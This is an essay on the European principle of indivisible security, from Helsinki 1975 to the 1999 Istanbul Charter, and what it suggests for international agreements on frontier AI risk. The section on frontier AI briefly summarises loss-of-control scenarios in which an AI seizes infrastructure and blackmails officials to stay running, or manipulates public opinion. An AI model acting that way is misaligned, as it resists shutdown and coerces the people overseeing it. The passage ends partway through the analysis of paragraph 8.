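# Indivisible Security and International Agreements on Frontier AI Risk

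## What indivisible security means and how it relates to AI risk

Indivisible security is the principle that the security of each state in a region is inseparable from that of the others. The United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly every state in Europe wrote it into the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the founding text of the conference that later became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Governments have reaffirmed it many times since, and Russia invoked it in December 2021 when it demanded that NATO stop admitting new members. Governments and researchers now talk about advanced artificial intelligence in a similar way, warning of a catastrophe that would strike every country, whichever one built the system.

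Europe's experience is a test of whether telling rival states that they share one fate helps them reach agreements they keep. European governments accepted this premise for half a century and still fell out over what it required of them. The European texts have nothing to do with AI, so the parallel rests on original analysis rather than an established literature.

### Three ideas in one phrase

The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), a Warsaw think tank, analyzed the idea of indivisible security while Russian troops were massing around Ukraine. PISM's *Contested Interpretations of the Indivisibility of Security* (2022) defines the principle as an inseparable link between each state's security and that of all others, together with an equal right to security. More specific obligations follow from it, including the pledge not to strengthen one's own security at the expense of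 others.

Indivisible security includes a factual claim, the interdependence claim, that insecurity in one state harms the rest. The OSCE's summary, *Our approach to security*, puts this more cautiously, saying that a lack of security in or among states "could affect the well-being of all". Because the claim is factual, it can hold for one danger and fail for another. Artem Kvartalnov, a scholar at Moscow's diplomatic university, doubts that it holds worldwide. *Indivisible Security and Collective Security Concepts* (Kvartalnov, 2021) argues that Latin American countries have no reason to care about North Korea's nuclear programme, and that real interdependence exists only within particular regions.

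The implications of an equal right to security depend on what "equal" means. If every state has an equal right to protect itself, a small state may join an alliance to do so. If every state should enjoy an equal amount of security, the alliance itself is a problem because it makes its members safer than their neighbours. Kvartalnov takes the second reading and concludes that military alliances embody unequal security and so have no place in a fully inclusive order.

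The remaining pledge, the no-expense rule, bars states from strengthening their security at other states' expense. It is in tension with the freedom-of-alliance clause, which lets every state choose or change its security arrangements. Arms control researchers Alexander Graef and Ulrich Kühn wrote in *A Letter from Moscow* (2022) that Western governments treat indivisible security mainly as the right to choose alliances freely, while Moscow treats it as the duty not to gain at others' expense.

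### Why the fact can hold and the rule still fail

In a hypothetical example, two neighbours, A and B, have missiles pointed at each other. A war would cause each a loss of 100, and both governments put the chance of one at 10 per cent, so each faces an expected loss of 10. A then builds a missile shield that would cut its own loss to 60. A knows that it has no plan to attack, and still puts the chance of war at 10 per cent. B cannot see A's intentions. It reasons that a neighbour with less to lose will be readier to threaten or fight, and raises its estimate to 15 per cent. B then builds enough extra missiles to overwhelm the shield, and both governments now think war more likely than before.

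| Stage | Expected losses as A reckons them | Expected losses as B reckons them |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shield | A 10, B 10 | A 10, B 10 |
| After A builds the shield | A 6, B 10 | A 9, B 15 |
| After B adds missiles | A 15, B 15 | A 15, B 15 |

The interdependence claim is true in every row. War would be a disaster for both, and the arms race leaves both worse off than at the start. But the no-expense rule gives no usable answer in the second row, where the dispute begins. A judges that the shield did B no harm, while B judges that it helped A a little and harmed B a lot. They disagree because each judgment depends on that government's own estimate of the chance of war, which no outsider can check.

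In what scholars of international relations call the security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make another less safe, the other responds, and both can end up in more danger even though neither wanted a fight. Kvartalnov quotes the analyst Michael MccGwire's summary that "one country's security can be another's insecurity".

Small changes to the wording do not fix the rule. If a breach occurs whenever a neighbour feels less safe, each state can veto the other's defences. A can invoke the rule too, since B's original missiles were the reason for the shield, so both states were in breach before either built anything new. If only hostile intent counts, no state will ever admit to a breach.

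Something similar happened with real missile defences. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a 1972 agreement with Moscow that limited such defences, and later planned a missile shield in Europe. Russia called this a violation of indivisible security. NATO tried hard to persuade Moscow that the shield was not aimed at Russia, but failed, and Russia developed hypersonic weapons to get past it. In 2018 a Russian deputy prime minister said that one of these weapons "almost nullifies" missile defence. Kvartalnov, who gives this account, adds that the weapons have in turn made NATO less secure.

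The 1972 missile defence treaty had a measurable trigger that others could check, which the no-expense rule lacks. Anyone with good satellites can count launch sites. Kvartalnov calls arms control the most evident practical form of indivisible security. That seems right, because a numerical limit lets states argue about a number instead of feelings. But such a limit will not keep anyone inside a treaty. The United States left the 1972 treaty, and Russia suspended its part in the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe in 2007 and abandoned it altogether in 2015.

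### Collective defence, collective security and "indivisible peace"

Indivisible security is easily confused with two older ideas, collective defence and collective security, which require quite different things of governments. In collective defence, the members of an alliance rule out war among themselves and treat an attack on one as an attack on all, as NATO's members do. In collective security, in the classic sense, a whole society of states promises to act together against any member that turns aggressor. The League of Nations, which states set up after the First World War to prevent another, rested on that promise. *Litvinov to the League of Nations* (Litvinov, 1938) describes the League's purpose as replacing military alliances with organised help for the victim of aggression.

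Kvartalnov defines the terms more starkly. Collective security is protection that a limited number of nations provide for a limited number of nations, whereas indivisible security means equal security for all nations, whatever their political, economic or ideological commitments. The first definition is contentious because it reduces collective security to something like NATO, which is narrower than what the League's founders wanted. But it does bring out a trade-off. An exclusive group can act quickly and punish a violator, but it alarms everyone outside. An inclusive arrangement avoids that alarm, but Kvartalnov finds that in practice it produces conferences, councils and some limits on weapons, without mutual guarantees or a good way to deal with a state that cheats.

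The idea of a shared fate predates the Helsinki text. Its best-known early advocate was Maxim Litvinov, the Soviet commissar for foreign affairs in the 1930s, whose slogan was that peace is indivisible. The chapter *From Stalin to Putin* (2023) explains that the slogan meant no nation could be at peace while another was not, and traces a line from it to the indivisible security that Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, has promoted.

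Litvinov developed the idea over several speeches. In *Litvinov before the Central Executive Committee* (1933), he told the Soviet legislature that fighting that began outside Soviet borders might still threaten the country. When the Soviet Union joined the League in September 1934, he argued that nobody could localise a war and that war would bring misfortune to neutrals and belligerents alike. The historical study *A League of Their Own* identifies this passage as an early allusion to the slogan. In March 1936, German troops marched into the Rhineland, which treaties required Germany to keep free of soldiers, and Hitler offered his neighbours separate non-aggression pacts. Litvinov told the League's council that such pacts would keep each signatory from acting while Germany attacked another country. He wanted security for all the nations of Europe and, in *German Denunciation of the Treaty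 of Locarno* (1936), rejected a "half-peace which is not peace at all but war".

The next few years proved him right about the facts, but the agreements failed anyway. Italy invaded Abyssinia, now Ethiopia, in October 1935, and the League imposed economic sanctions that left out coal, iron, steel and oil. The Soviet Union and Romania were the largest exporters of oil to Italy. Moscow was willing to cut off the oil, according to *A League of Their Own*, but only if every other exporter did the same, so the oil kept flowing. Éamon de Valera, who led the Irish government, reminded the League's assembly in 1936 that more than fifty nations had solemnly promised to protect one another's independence, and said they had now come one by one to confess that "we can do nothing effective about it" (*Speech by Eamon de Valera at the League of Nations Assembly*). In August 1939 Moscow signed its own pact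 with Hitler, and that December the League expelled the Soviet Union for invading Finland.

So a belief in shared danger did not settle what states should do about it or who would bear the burden. Litvinov saw Europe's shared fate as a reason to join forces against an aggressor, while the later no-expense rule treated it as a reason for each state to restrain itself.

### What kind of promise, and where in the text

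How far any of this obliges a government depends on the kind of document it signed and where the words appear in it. A treaty is legally binding, so international law requires the parties to perform it, and a breach has legal consequences. A politically binding text is a commitment that governments adopt but nobody can enforce as a treaty. The OSCE has no founding treaty, and it explains that its states make decisions by consensus and that these decisions bind them politically but not legally. Lavrov complained in 2017 that some European states had clear legal guarantees while others had to make do with promises that no one would fulfil. The states with legal guarantees were NATO's members.

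An agreement's preamble gives the reasons for it, and its operative clauses state what the parties must do. Lawyers may use the preamble to interpret the clauses, but a preamble alone seldom requires anything of the parties. In an AI agreement, "Recognising that advanced AI may endanger all humanity" would belong in the preamble, while "Each party shall notify the others before training a model that uses more than a stated amount of computing power" would be an operative clause with a measurable trigger. PISM places the indivisibility of security in the preamble of the Helsinki Final Act, and much of the later trouble comes from governments treating a statement of reasons as though it contained a precise duty.

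Vague wording is often deliberate. Diplomats use the term "constructive ambiguity" for language that lets parties who disagree sign the same text. Where every state holds a veto, as in the OSCE, it may be the only language they can all accept. The phrase "at the expense of" is ambiguous in this way. A government that fears alliances can sign it with missile bases in mind, while one that wants to join an alliance can sign it with invasions in mind. Both get a document and better relations for a while, but the disagreement remains, and either side can raise it again when relations are at their worst, citing the other's signature.

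### Frontier AI and the dangers said to be shared

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write, program, analyse and carry out long tasks across many fields, unlike systems built for one job such as recognising faces. The dangers that people most often describe as common to all states are loss of control over such models, engineered pathogens and large cyberattacks. *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, a survey from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), includes all three.

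Loss of control is the possibility that an AI system evades the people who try to limit it or shut it down. Boulanin and colleagues describe two scenarios from AI safety researchers. In one, a system seizes critical infrastructure and blackmails officials into leaving it running. In the other, it manipulates public opinion until governments or companies make choices that serve its goals. Boulanin and colleagues called the idea highly contested in November 2025. Many people in the field thought it implausible and a distraction from present harms, while others, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, thought it increasingly plausible.

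One misuse risk is that someone uses a biological design tool or a knowledgeable chatbot to engineer a pathogen. Another is that someone uses AI for cyberattacks, which has already happened. In August 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that criminals had used its model Claude to run parts of an extortion campaign, including deciding which data to steal and how much ransom to demand.

The shared-catastrophe framing presents such a danger as one that would harm every state, rivals included, and therefore as a reason to agree on limits. Its proponents would argue, roughly, that neither an AI system that escapes control nor a new disease will stay within the country where it originated, so an accident in one state would also harm its rivals. Each state therefore has reason to want limits on its rivals' most dangerous work, and they can agree to limit everyone's. They don't have to like or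 trust each other, because fear for themselves is motive enough. Boulanin and colleagues report that people worried about loss of control make the core of this argument. These people call for more cooperation between the big powers, especially the United States and China, on the grounds that the states leading in AI have a common interest in keeping powerful systems from going rogue.

This is the interdependence claim applied to the whole world instead of one continent, and its strength varies with the danger. It is strongest for loss of control, where whoever builds the AI might well be the first victim. An engineered pathogen can spread back to whoever released it, though a reckless group may not care. The claim is weakest for cyberattacks, because attackers can choose their targets, and a government that expects to launch such attacks has much less reason to see them as a shared danger.

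Boulanin and colleagues also note that the countries best placed to use frontier AI could pull ahead in science and would probably use that lead to modernise their arsenals. This is why some commentators place the most advanced systems at the centre of great-power competition. It also puts the AI developer in the position of state A with its shield. A model that finds flaws in a country's own software, so that engineers can repair them, can also find flaws in a rival's software, and the rival has no easy way to tell which purpose the model is being used for.

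Rivals have had some success acting on one shared danger, nuclear proliferation. Russia was sceptical of putting heavy pressure on North Korea, yet in 2017 it let severe sanctions through the UN Security Council. Kvartalnov attributes this to the nature of nuclear proliferation, which threatens states regardless of their political disputes. It also helped that the threat came from a third party. Advocates of the shared-catastrophe framing are in effect treating runaway AI as that third party, and their argument will persuade Washington and Beijing only to the extent that each fears runaway AI more than it fears the other.

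## The Helsinki Final Act and its first readings, 1975 to 1992

In November 1972, at Finland's invitation, diplomats from both Cold War blocs and from the neutral states began talks outside Helsinki. Their governments feared one another and wanted nearly opposite things from the meeting. The Soviet Union had been proposing a European security conference since 1954. Christian Nünlist writes in *Helsinki+40 in the Historical Context* that its aim then was to drive the United States out of Europe. By the mid-1960s, Moscow mainly wanted Western governments to accept the borders of 1945, including the division of Germany.

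The Soviet-led Warsaw Pact renewed the proposal in March 1969, months after its troops had crushed the reform movement in Czechoslovakia. The 104 diplomatic documents in Bürgisser and Zala's *Geneva, Helsinki, and the Making of the CSCE* show how governments reacted. Japan's ambassador in London expected the parties to end up "sleeping in the same bed but dreaming different dreams". Polish officials saw the conference as "a convenient tool for achieving the fundamental objectives of our policy", above all recognition of Poland's western border with Germany. West German officials wanted more contact between ordinary people in East and West, which they thought would be the clearest sign of whether détente was real. Polish officials feared that such contact would be a channel for "ideological infiltration".

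The blocs were also divided internally. Nünlist credits the nine members of the European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union, with pressing for human rights. The United States, like the Soviet Union, mostly wanted to stabilise the status quo, and NATO members such as Greece, Turkey and Portugal did not support the human-rights agenda. Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland, which belonged to no alliance, sided with the nine in treating military security, trade and human rights as parts of one whole. In the Eastern bloc, Romania liked the language of sovereignty and non-intervention because it offered some protection from the Soviet Union.

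By June 1973 the diplomats had a mandate for the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), renamed the OSCE at the start of 1995. The CSCE's *Final Recommendation of the Helsinki Consultations* (1973) lists ten principles for relations between states, along with matters such as family reunification and access to foreign newspapers. Its mandate on security does not mention indivisibility, which negotiators seem to have added during the drafting that followed, most of it in Geneva.

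### Where the phrase stands

Thirty-five states signed the CSCE's *Final Act* (1975) on 1 August of that year. In the fifth of the six clauses in the preamble to its security chapter, they recognized "the indivisibility of security in Europe" and their common interest in cooperation. They did not define the phrase or attach a duty to it, and indivisibility is not among the ten principles that follow.

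The Final Act's principles contain duties that can conflict. Principle I includes the freedom-of-alliance clause, the right "to be or not to be a party to treaties of alliance". In Principle VI the states promised not to intervene in one another's internal affairs, and in Principle VII they promised to respect human rights. They gave all ten principles equal weight, "each of them being interpreted taking into account the others", so a government accused of violating one could defend itself by citing another.

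Arie Bloed, in *OSCE Principles*, describes the whole list as skilled drafting that covered major differences with compromise language. His best example concerns borders. The Soviet bloc got its principle that frontiers were inviolable, while Western negotiators got a sentence allowing states to change frontiers peacefully and by agreement. But they had to accept its placement under sovereign equality, where it looked less like an exception to inviolability. The details mattered a great deal to Bonn, which hoped to reunite Germany one day. West German talking points from February 1975, quoted by the historian Hakkarainen, called inserting a comma "an indispensable goal". Fifteen years later the two German states united by agreement, and Nünlist thinks the clause made that possible.

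Few people at the time expected anything of the sort. Roy Reeve, a young British diplomat in Geneva, wrote a parody called "Ultimate Act", whose imaginary signatories declared that they "are not committed to anything". The parody, which Bürgisser and Zala found in the Swiss archives, fairly describes the indivisibility recital but not the rest of the Final Act, in which governments made politically binding promises on some very awkward subjects.

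### Two readings of 1975

The phrase had no fixed meaning, so each side interpreted it differently. Graef and Kühn write that for the West and the neutral states, indivisibility meant above all that human rights applied inside the Eastern bloc too, since the security of individuals there was part of Europe's security. The Soviet Union emphasised sovereign equality, the non-use of force, non-intervention, and each state's right to choose its own political system.

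Both sides could quote the Final Act. Principle VII strongly supports the Western reading, since in it the signatories called respect for human rights "an essential factor for the peace". Moscow could cite Principle VI to reply that how a government treated its citizens was a domestic matter. Neither reading really comes from the recital on indivisibility, and governments used the word as a label for the principles they preferred.

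Accounts differ on how much Moscow conceded in 1975. Philip Remler (2019), in *Russia and Cooperative Security in Europe*, describes a bargain in which the Soviet Union won recognition of its borders and, implicitly, of its sphere of influence. In return it accepted that human-rights violations anywhere were everyone's concern. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, maintained in private that accepting the human-rights articles redeemed the invasion of Czechoslovakia. Bloed describes a smaller concession. Communist governments went on calling their human-rights records internal affairs, and the CSCE states did not explicitly rule out that defence until 1991. Bloed's account seems more accurate, since a concession that governments kept contesting for sixteen years settled little.

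The Soviet reading was also riskier for Moscow than it looked. The signatories had promised non-intervention "regardless of their mutual relations", which covered allies as well as adversaries. NATO had gone into the talks hoping to limit the Brezhnev doctrine, the Soviet claim to a right to intervene in socialist countries that strayed. On a plain reading, another invasion like that of Czechoslovakia in 1968 would have broken the non-intervention principle Moscow valued so highly.

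Neither reading included the no-expense rule. In the 1970s, the argument over indivisibility was about how governments treated their own citizens, and hardly at all about whether one state's alliances harmed another.

### From voluntary notice to inspections

The Final Act made a modest start on military matters. The signatories agreed to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. States whose territory extended beyond Europe, most importantly the Soviet Union, had to report only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of their European frontiers. Inviting foreign observers was voluntary, and the host set the terms. Graef and Kühn write that these measures were meant to "observe and inspect" military activities, but the 1975 text gives no right of inspection.

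That right came eleven years later. At a follow-up meeting in Madrid from 1980 to 1983, the states agreed to negotiate stronger measures, even though the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan and Poland's government had imposed martial law. In *European Security in Flux*, Fred Tanner (2025) takes this as evidence that the process could survive a very bad period in East-West relations. The negotiations opened in Stockholm in January 1984 and made little progress until the late summer of 1986, when the Soviet Union said it would accept inspections on its territory.

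The CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) lowered the threshold for notice to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks and lengthened the notice to 42 days. It obliged states to invite observers to larger exercises and to exchange calendars of planned activities every year. It also contained an inspection procedure that worked as follows:

1. A state that doubted another's compliance named an area and gave its reasons.
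2. The other state had to reply within 24 hours and let the inspectors into the country within 36 hours of the request.
3. Up to four inspectors then had 48 hours to look around, from the ground, the air or both.
4. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state.

Under the cleverest provision, an inspection went ahead even if the two governments disagreed about whether the reasons for requesting it were valid. The trigger was perception-based, because one side's doubt was enough, whether or not anyone else found it reasonable. Such a trigger is much easier to accept when it leads only to a short visit, a limited number of times a year, than under the no-expense rule, where one government's fear could become a reason to forbid another government's missile shield or alliance.

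A country's allies could have used up its yearly quota of three inspections and so kept adversaries from inspecting it. In an annex, the states therefore promised not to use their alliance rights to get around the purpose of the system.

The Los Angeles Times reported in *Europe Security Pact Approved* that the Soviet Union had for the first time accepted automatic inspections of conventional forces deep in its territory. *Accord at Stockholm*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, concluded that no state could now mass its forces without promptly having to account for it and accept inspection. Tanner thinks Mikhail Gorbachev's acceptance of inspections made possible the intrusive checks in later arms treaties, including the 1990 treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe.

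States can get around measurable triggers by staying just below them or using the exceptions. The Stockholm negotiators exempted from the 42-day rule exercises that began without warning to the troops involved. Decades later, Western governments accused Russia of exploiting the successor agreement by splitting large exercises into small ones and by calling snap exercises. Other governments can still investigate such accusations, because they concern troop numbers and dates.

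The idea of indivisible security probably did little directly to produce the Stockholm document. The word "indivisible" does not appear in it, and the negotiators based their measures on the duty to refrain from the threat or use of force. Helsinki gave them the habit of meeting again and a first set of weak measures that they could improve. Without follow-up meetings, the vague 1975 text would have had little lasting effect.

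### The Helsinki effect

The effects of the human-rights pledges were harder to predict. In *The Helsinki Effect* (2001), the political scientist Daniel Thomas argued that they helped to bring down communist rule. Eastern governments accepted these pledges, which they expected to ignore, largely to secure the border provisions. But they also published the text at home, including Principle VII, which confirmed "the right of the individual to know and act upon his rights". In 1976 dissidents in Moscow formed a group to monitor Soviet compliance, and the following year the Czechoslovak activists of Charter 77 cited their own government's signature. Western governments then raised such cases at the follow-up meetings, the first of which John Fry's *The Helsinki Process* (1993) called a "test of wills".

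Thomas's mechanism requires governments to sign something specific enough for citizens to quote and to keep attending meetings where others can quote it too, but they need not be sincere. Nünlist, citing Thomas and the historian Sarah Snyder, also attributes the strategy's success to the combination of the pledges and the regular reviews.

The argument has limits, partly because hardly anyone at the time foresaw the Final Act's effects. Many in the West considered the Final Act a sell-out that endorsed the partition of Europe, and the Swiss diplomat Ernesto Thalmann predicted that everyone would forget the agreement as soon as it was signed. Nünlist's praise for a "brilliant, visionary strategy" is thus partly hindsight.

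The pledges also failed for years to protect the people who relied on them. Soviet authorities imprisoned leading members of the Moscow group, which dissolved itself in 1982. *Giving Real Life to Helsinki Accords* (1986), drafted by activists, still used the Final Act as its standard but said that Europe had considerably less security and cooperation than in 1975.

The hardest objection to Thomas's claim is that the collapse of communist rule had other causes. Communist economies were in trouble by the 1980s, and Gorbachev chose not to use force to keep allied governments in power in 1989. Without that choice, the monitoring groups might have mattered little, and it is hard to say how far years of pressure over human rights shaped it. Bürgisser and Zala write only that the Helsinki process contributed to the collapse "in the eyes of some". The modest version of Thomas's claim, that the pledges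 gave dissidents a standard and an audience they would otherwise have lacked, looks sound. It is much harder to establish that the pledges led directly to the fall of the Berlin Wall.

This kind of success also makes the next negotiation harder. The Soviet leadership grew tired of what Nünlist calls human-rights tribunals at the follow-up meetings. A government that has seen others use a vague promise against it has good reason to be more suspicious of the next one.

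### Paris, 1990

By November 1990 Gorbachev's government had accepted much of the Western reading. In the CSCE's *Charter of Paris for a New Europe* (1990), the leaders moved indivisibility from the recitals into the body of the text, declared each state's security "inseparably linked" to that of all the others, and undertook to build democracy "as the only system of government of our nations". Graef and Kühn consider this a large shift from 1975 that commentators often overlook. Indivisibility had been a loose acknowledgement of interests shared by enemies, and it now described a community of democracies.

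Marc Perrin de Brichambaut (2026), who ran the OSCE's secretariat from 2005 to 2011, sees the Charter as both the conclusion of the Cold War and the start of a complicated effort to build new arrangements. The sentences around the phrase on indivisible security show how little the leaders had settled about those arrangements. Just before it, they promised to respect "each other's freedom of choice" in security relations. Just after it, they drew one practical conclusion, to cooperate on confidence-building, arms control and disarmament. They did not say what would happen if one state's free choice alarmed another.

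The same month, NATO and Warsaw Pact members issued the *Joint Declaration of Twenty-Two States*, which came a little closer to a rule of restraint. They recognised that their security was "inextricably linked" to that of all CSCE states, and undertook to keep only the forces they needed to prevent war and defend themselves effectively. But this limit was based on each state's own defence needs, not on how its forces affected its neighbours' security.

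### Helsinki again, 1992

According to Graef and Kühn, the no-expense rule first appeared at the Helsinki summit of July 1992. In paragraph 23 of the CSCE's *Helsinki Document 1992*, the leaders declared that no state in their community "will strengthen its security at the expense of the security of other States". Some accounts trace the rule back to 1975, but the main texts support Graef and Kühn.

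| Text | What it has on indivisibility | No-expense rule | Freedom to choose alliances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final Act, 1975 | One recital | No | Yes, in Principle I |
| Stockholm document, 1986 | Nothing | No | Yes, recalled in an annex |
| Charter of Paris, 1990 | A statement in the body of the text | No | Yes, as freedom to choose "security arrangements" |
| Helsinki summit declaration, 1992 | A statement in paragraph 23 | Yes | Not repeated, though leaders reaffirmed the principles of 1975 |

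The closest the Final Act comes to this rule is a promise that states would proceed from "respect for the security interests of all" when working on détente and disarmament. The Madrid mandate of 1983, which the Stockholm negotiators quoted, refers to "equal respect" for those interests. Respecting a neighbour's interests means taking them into account, which is a much weaker obligation than never gaining at the neighbour's expense. Accounts that date the rule to 1975 may confuse the two. An earlier version of the rule would have to be elsewhere in the follow-up documents, such as those of Madrid or of Vienna in 1989.

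When the leaders stated the no-expense rule in 1992, war had returned to the CSCE region, and they discussed the fighting at length in their declaration. They also called for the withdrawal of foreign troops, in practice Russian ones, from the Baltic states. Immediately after stating the rule, they called it their "resolute message to States which resort to the threat or use of force". So the rule began as a warning to aggressors. In the same declaration they welcomed NATO's adaptation and praised its role in European security, which makes it hard to believe that they saw the alliance as a breach of the rule. This does not quite settle whether they would have seen enlargement as a breach, because NATO had not yet admitted any former Warsaw Pact state apart from the territory of East Germany.

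But the leaders stated the rule in general terms and named aggressors as its target in the next sentence. Anyone could later quote the rule without mentioning aggressors, and this became even easier once governments placed it beside the freedom-of-alliance clause, as they did in the Istanbul Charter of 1999. If the leaders had written that no state would strengthen its security *by the threat or use of force*, the rule would have repeated existing promises, but it would have been far harder to use against an alliance.

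Another small but useful change of wording left more room for alliances. In Paris the leaders had spoken of "equal security for all our countries", and in Helsinki they spoke of "equal rights of security". No one seems to have treated the difference as important at the time.

The 1992 declaration was blunter on human rights, repeating a formula from a meeting in Moscow the previous year that human-rights commitments were "matters of direct and legitimate concern to all participating States". On paper, this ruled out the old Soviet defence of non-intervention. Bloed reports that several governments began to invoke non-intervention again after about 2000, with Russia, for example, treating the war in Chechnya as an internal affair.

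### NATO's own indivisible security

Remler writes that for a short time after the Cold War, Russia believed the CSCE might replace NATO as the forum for all of Europe's security. Russia would have had a greater say there and perhaps a veto. But German reunification made the leaders of Britain, France and Poland, among others, nervous about an enlarged Germany, and they wanted the United States to stay committed to NATO.

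NATO meanwhile adopted the phrase. Graef and Kühn trace it through the alliance's 1991 and 1999 strategic concepts, the documents in which members set out their common purpose. There it meant that the allies' security was inseparable, and above all that America's security was tied to Europe's. The CSCE leaders who adopted the no-expense rule in 1992, including Russia's, welcomed NATO's new strategic concept in the same declaration. They endorsed one use of the phrase that covered all CSCE states and another that covered only the NATO allies, apparently without noticing any conflict.

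Inside NATO, the members' treaty promise of collective defence backed the phrase "indivisible security", so they needed no separate rule to decide whether an American missile battery in Europe came at a fellow member's expense. A state outside the alliance might see the same battery as coming at its own expense. Graef and Kühn conclude that indivisible security became a reality, but only for the West.

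The two uses conflicted directly over missile defence. NATO's leaders first linked missile defence to indivisible security at their Prague summit in 2002. In their 2010 strategic concept they wrote that defending against missile attack "contributes to the indivisible security of the Alliance". Russia used the same phrase to oppose NATO's missile defence.

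## The Istanbul Charter, the Medvedev draft and Astana, 1999 to 2010

In 1994, while NATO was planning to admit former members of the Warsaw Pact, Russia proposed placing the CSCE above it. Ghebali's *The Contribution of the Istanbul Document 1999 to European Security and Co-operation* describes a plan to give the CSCE a legally binding charter and a governing body modelled on the UN Security Council. The CSCE would then have coordinated all the other organisations in the region, from NATO to the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a grouping of former Soviet republics. The other governments would not accept this, but they renamed the CSCE the OSCE and agreed to start discussing a "model" of security for the twenty-first century.

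Russia invoked indivisible security in its campaign to contain NATO. Kühn, in *Medvedev's Proposals for a New European Security Order*, cites a 1995 speech to an OSCE meeting in which Nikolai Afanasjevski, a deputy foreign minister, said that no state should ensure its own security at the expense of others. Governments had adopted that rule in 1992 as a warning to aggressors.

The discussion went slowly, producing little more than an informal list of risks in 1995. At the Lisbon summit in December 1996, the leaders said only that they were ready to "consider developing" a charter. In 1997 the United States still opposed any drafting, and Russia seemed less interested than before because it was negotiating directly with NATO.

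### The Founding Act and its missing number

Those negotiations ended in Paris on 27 May 1997, when President Boris Yeltsin and the leaders of the sixteen NATO countries signed the NATO–Russia Founding Act. According to Mendelsohn's *The NATO Russian Founding Act*, the act's main purpose was to limit the damage that NATO's decision to enlarge had done to relations with Russia.

In the 1997 NATO-Russia Founding Act, the two sides take indivisible security as their starting point and promise to respect every state's "inherent right to choose the means to ensure their own security". They also set up a joint council and agree to consult there promptly if a member "perceives a threat" to its security. A member's perception is enough to trigger consultation, but this is harmless because it leads only to a meeting. The Act gives neither side "a right of veto over the actions of the other", so it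 is clearer about who could stop whom than anything the OSCE adopted later.

NATO was much less clear about troops. It declared that "in the current and foreseeable security environment" it would defend its members by being able to reinforce them "rather than by additional permanent stationing of substantial combat forces". The negotiators did not define "substantial", and "permanent" and "foreseeable" are hardly more precise.

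The signatories disagreed from the start about what they had signed. Yeltsin called the Act "a firm and absolute commitment for all signatory states", while an adviser to President Clinton said it was not legally binding and put no outside limits on NATO's military policy. Both governments also had critics at home. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, thought Russia had in effect gained a veto, and the leader of Russia's Communists called the Act a "complete and unconditional surrender". Mendelsohn concluded that nobody clearly understood what it implied.

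Dyner, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2018), in *How Russian Violations of the 1997 Founding Act Influence NATO-Russia Relations*, report that in 1998 and 1999 Russia took "substantial" to mean more than one brigade (usually up to 5,000 soldiers) in each new member country. The allies indirectly agreed, but in 2008 and 2009 Russia proposed a limit of one brigade in all the new members together. Twelve countries had joined by then, so the proposal would have reduced the total allowed from about 60,000 soldiers to about 5,000.

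This mattered after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. NATO placed four battle groups of about 1,000 soldiers each in Poland and the Baltic states, and the United States sent an armoured brigade that rotated through several countries. A study by William Alberque, summarised in the NATO Defense College's *New Research Division Publication* (2016), found that none of the alliance's new measures came near the limits as the negotiators had understood them. Dyner and colleagues agree that the battle groups fit even Russia's later definition, but they judge the American brigade by the older one. Adding that brigade would break the limit if, as Russia counts it, the limit is one brigade in total. They also argue that the pledge depended on the conditions of 1997, which Russia had destroyed. Russia continued to accuse NATO of a breach, including in a foreign ministry official's interview with Interfax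 (2022).

A numerical limit in the 1997 text would have stopped either side from changing how large a force the promise allowed twelve years later, though the parties could still have disputed whether rotating troops are "permanent". If an AI agreement restricted "substantial" training runs and left the threshold for later, the meaning of "substantial" could shift in the same way, probably faster, because the largest runs grow every year.

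### Drafting the Charter

With the Founding Act signed, the OSCE governments decided in December 1997 to write a politically binding charter after all. At the suggestion of the United States, they postponed the 1998 summit by a year to finish the charter. Ghebali counts 178 formal proposals and comments, and the drafters were still issuing revisions on 18 November 1999, the day before the leaders signed.

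He blames Russia for most of the delay, because it kept submitting detailed plans that nearly everyone else thought unrealistic or undesirable. It wanted a council of heads of state, a new political committee and binding decisions. It also wanted to rule out "consensus minus one", the procedure the other states had used to suspend Yugoslavia in 1992 without its agreement. Only Belarus supported the overhaul.

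In spring 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia over its treatment of Kosovo's Albanians, without authorisation from the UN Security Council. Later that year, Russia went back to war in Chechnya. Having seen NATO intervene in Yugoslavia, Russia wanted to prevent outside intervention in its own war. It rejected every proposal that would have made it easier for the OSCE to act inside a member state, so the Charter provides for help only to governments that ask for it. The other governments also worded the summit's statement on Chechnya mildly enough for Yeltsin to approve it. They strongly reaffirmed Russia's territorial integrity and only acknowledged the "humanitarian situation".

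The two sides also disagreed on alliances. Russia asked for protection for the interests of countries outside any alliance and for a promise not to place nuclear weapons in foreign countries. Some CIS states supported Russia by proposing nuclear-free zones, but Poland, Romania and Turkey objected. European Union members asked the OSCE to confirm that every state could freely choose or change its security arrangements. They also wanted to bar any state or organisation from claiming the leading role in keeping Europe's peace, and to ban foreign troops from any country unless that country consented or the Security Council authorised them.

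Neither of Russia's requests reached the final text. The EU got everything it wanted except the ban on foreign troops. Instead, the summit's declaration welcomed Russia's promise to withdraw its troops from Moldova by the end of 2002. Small countries such as Malta got a modest concession. Russia had suggested giving "all possible assistance" to a state under threat, and the governments reduced this to a promise to consult that state promptly.

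### Paragraph 8, sentence by sentence

The result of the argument over alliances is paragraph 8 of the OSCE's *Charter for European Security* (1999). It has six sentences.

The leaders begin with "an equal right to security" for each state, without saying whether they mean an equal right to seek protection or a right to equal protection. In the freedom-of-alliance clause that follows, every state has an "inherent right" to be "free to choose or change its security arrangements, including treaties of alliance". An inherent right comes with being a state, so it does not depend on a neighbour's goodwill.

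The third sentence adds the right to neutrality. In the fourth, each state promises to respect the rights of all others "in these regards", which most naturally means the rights in the sentences just before it.

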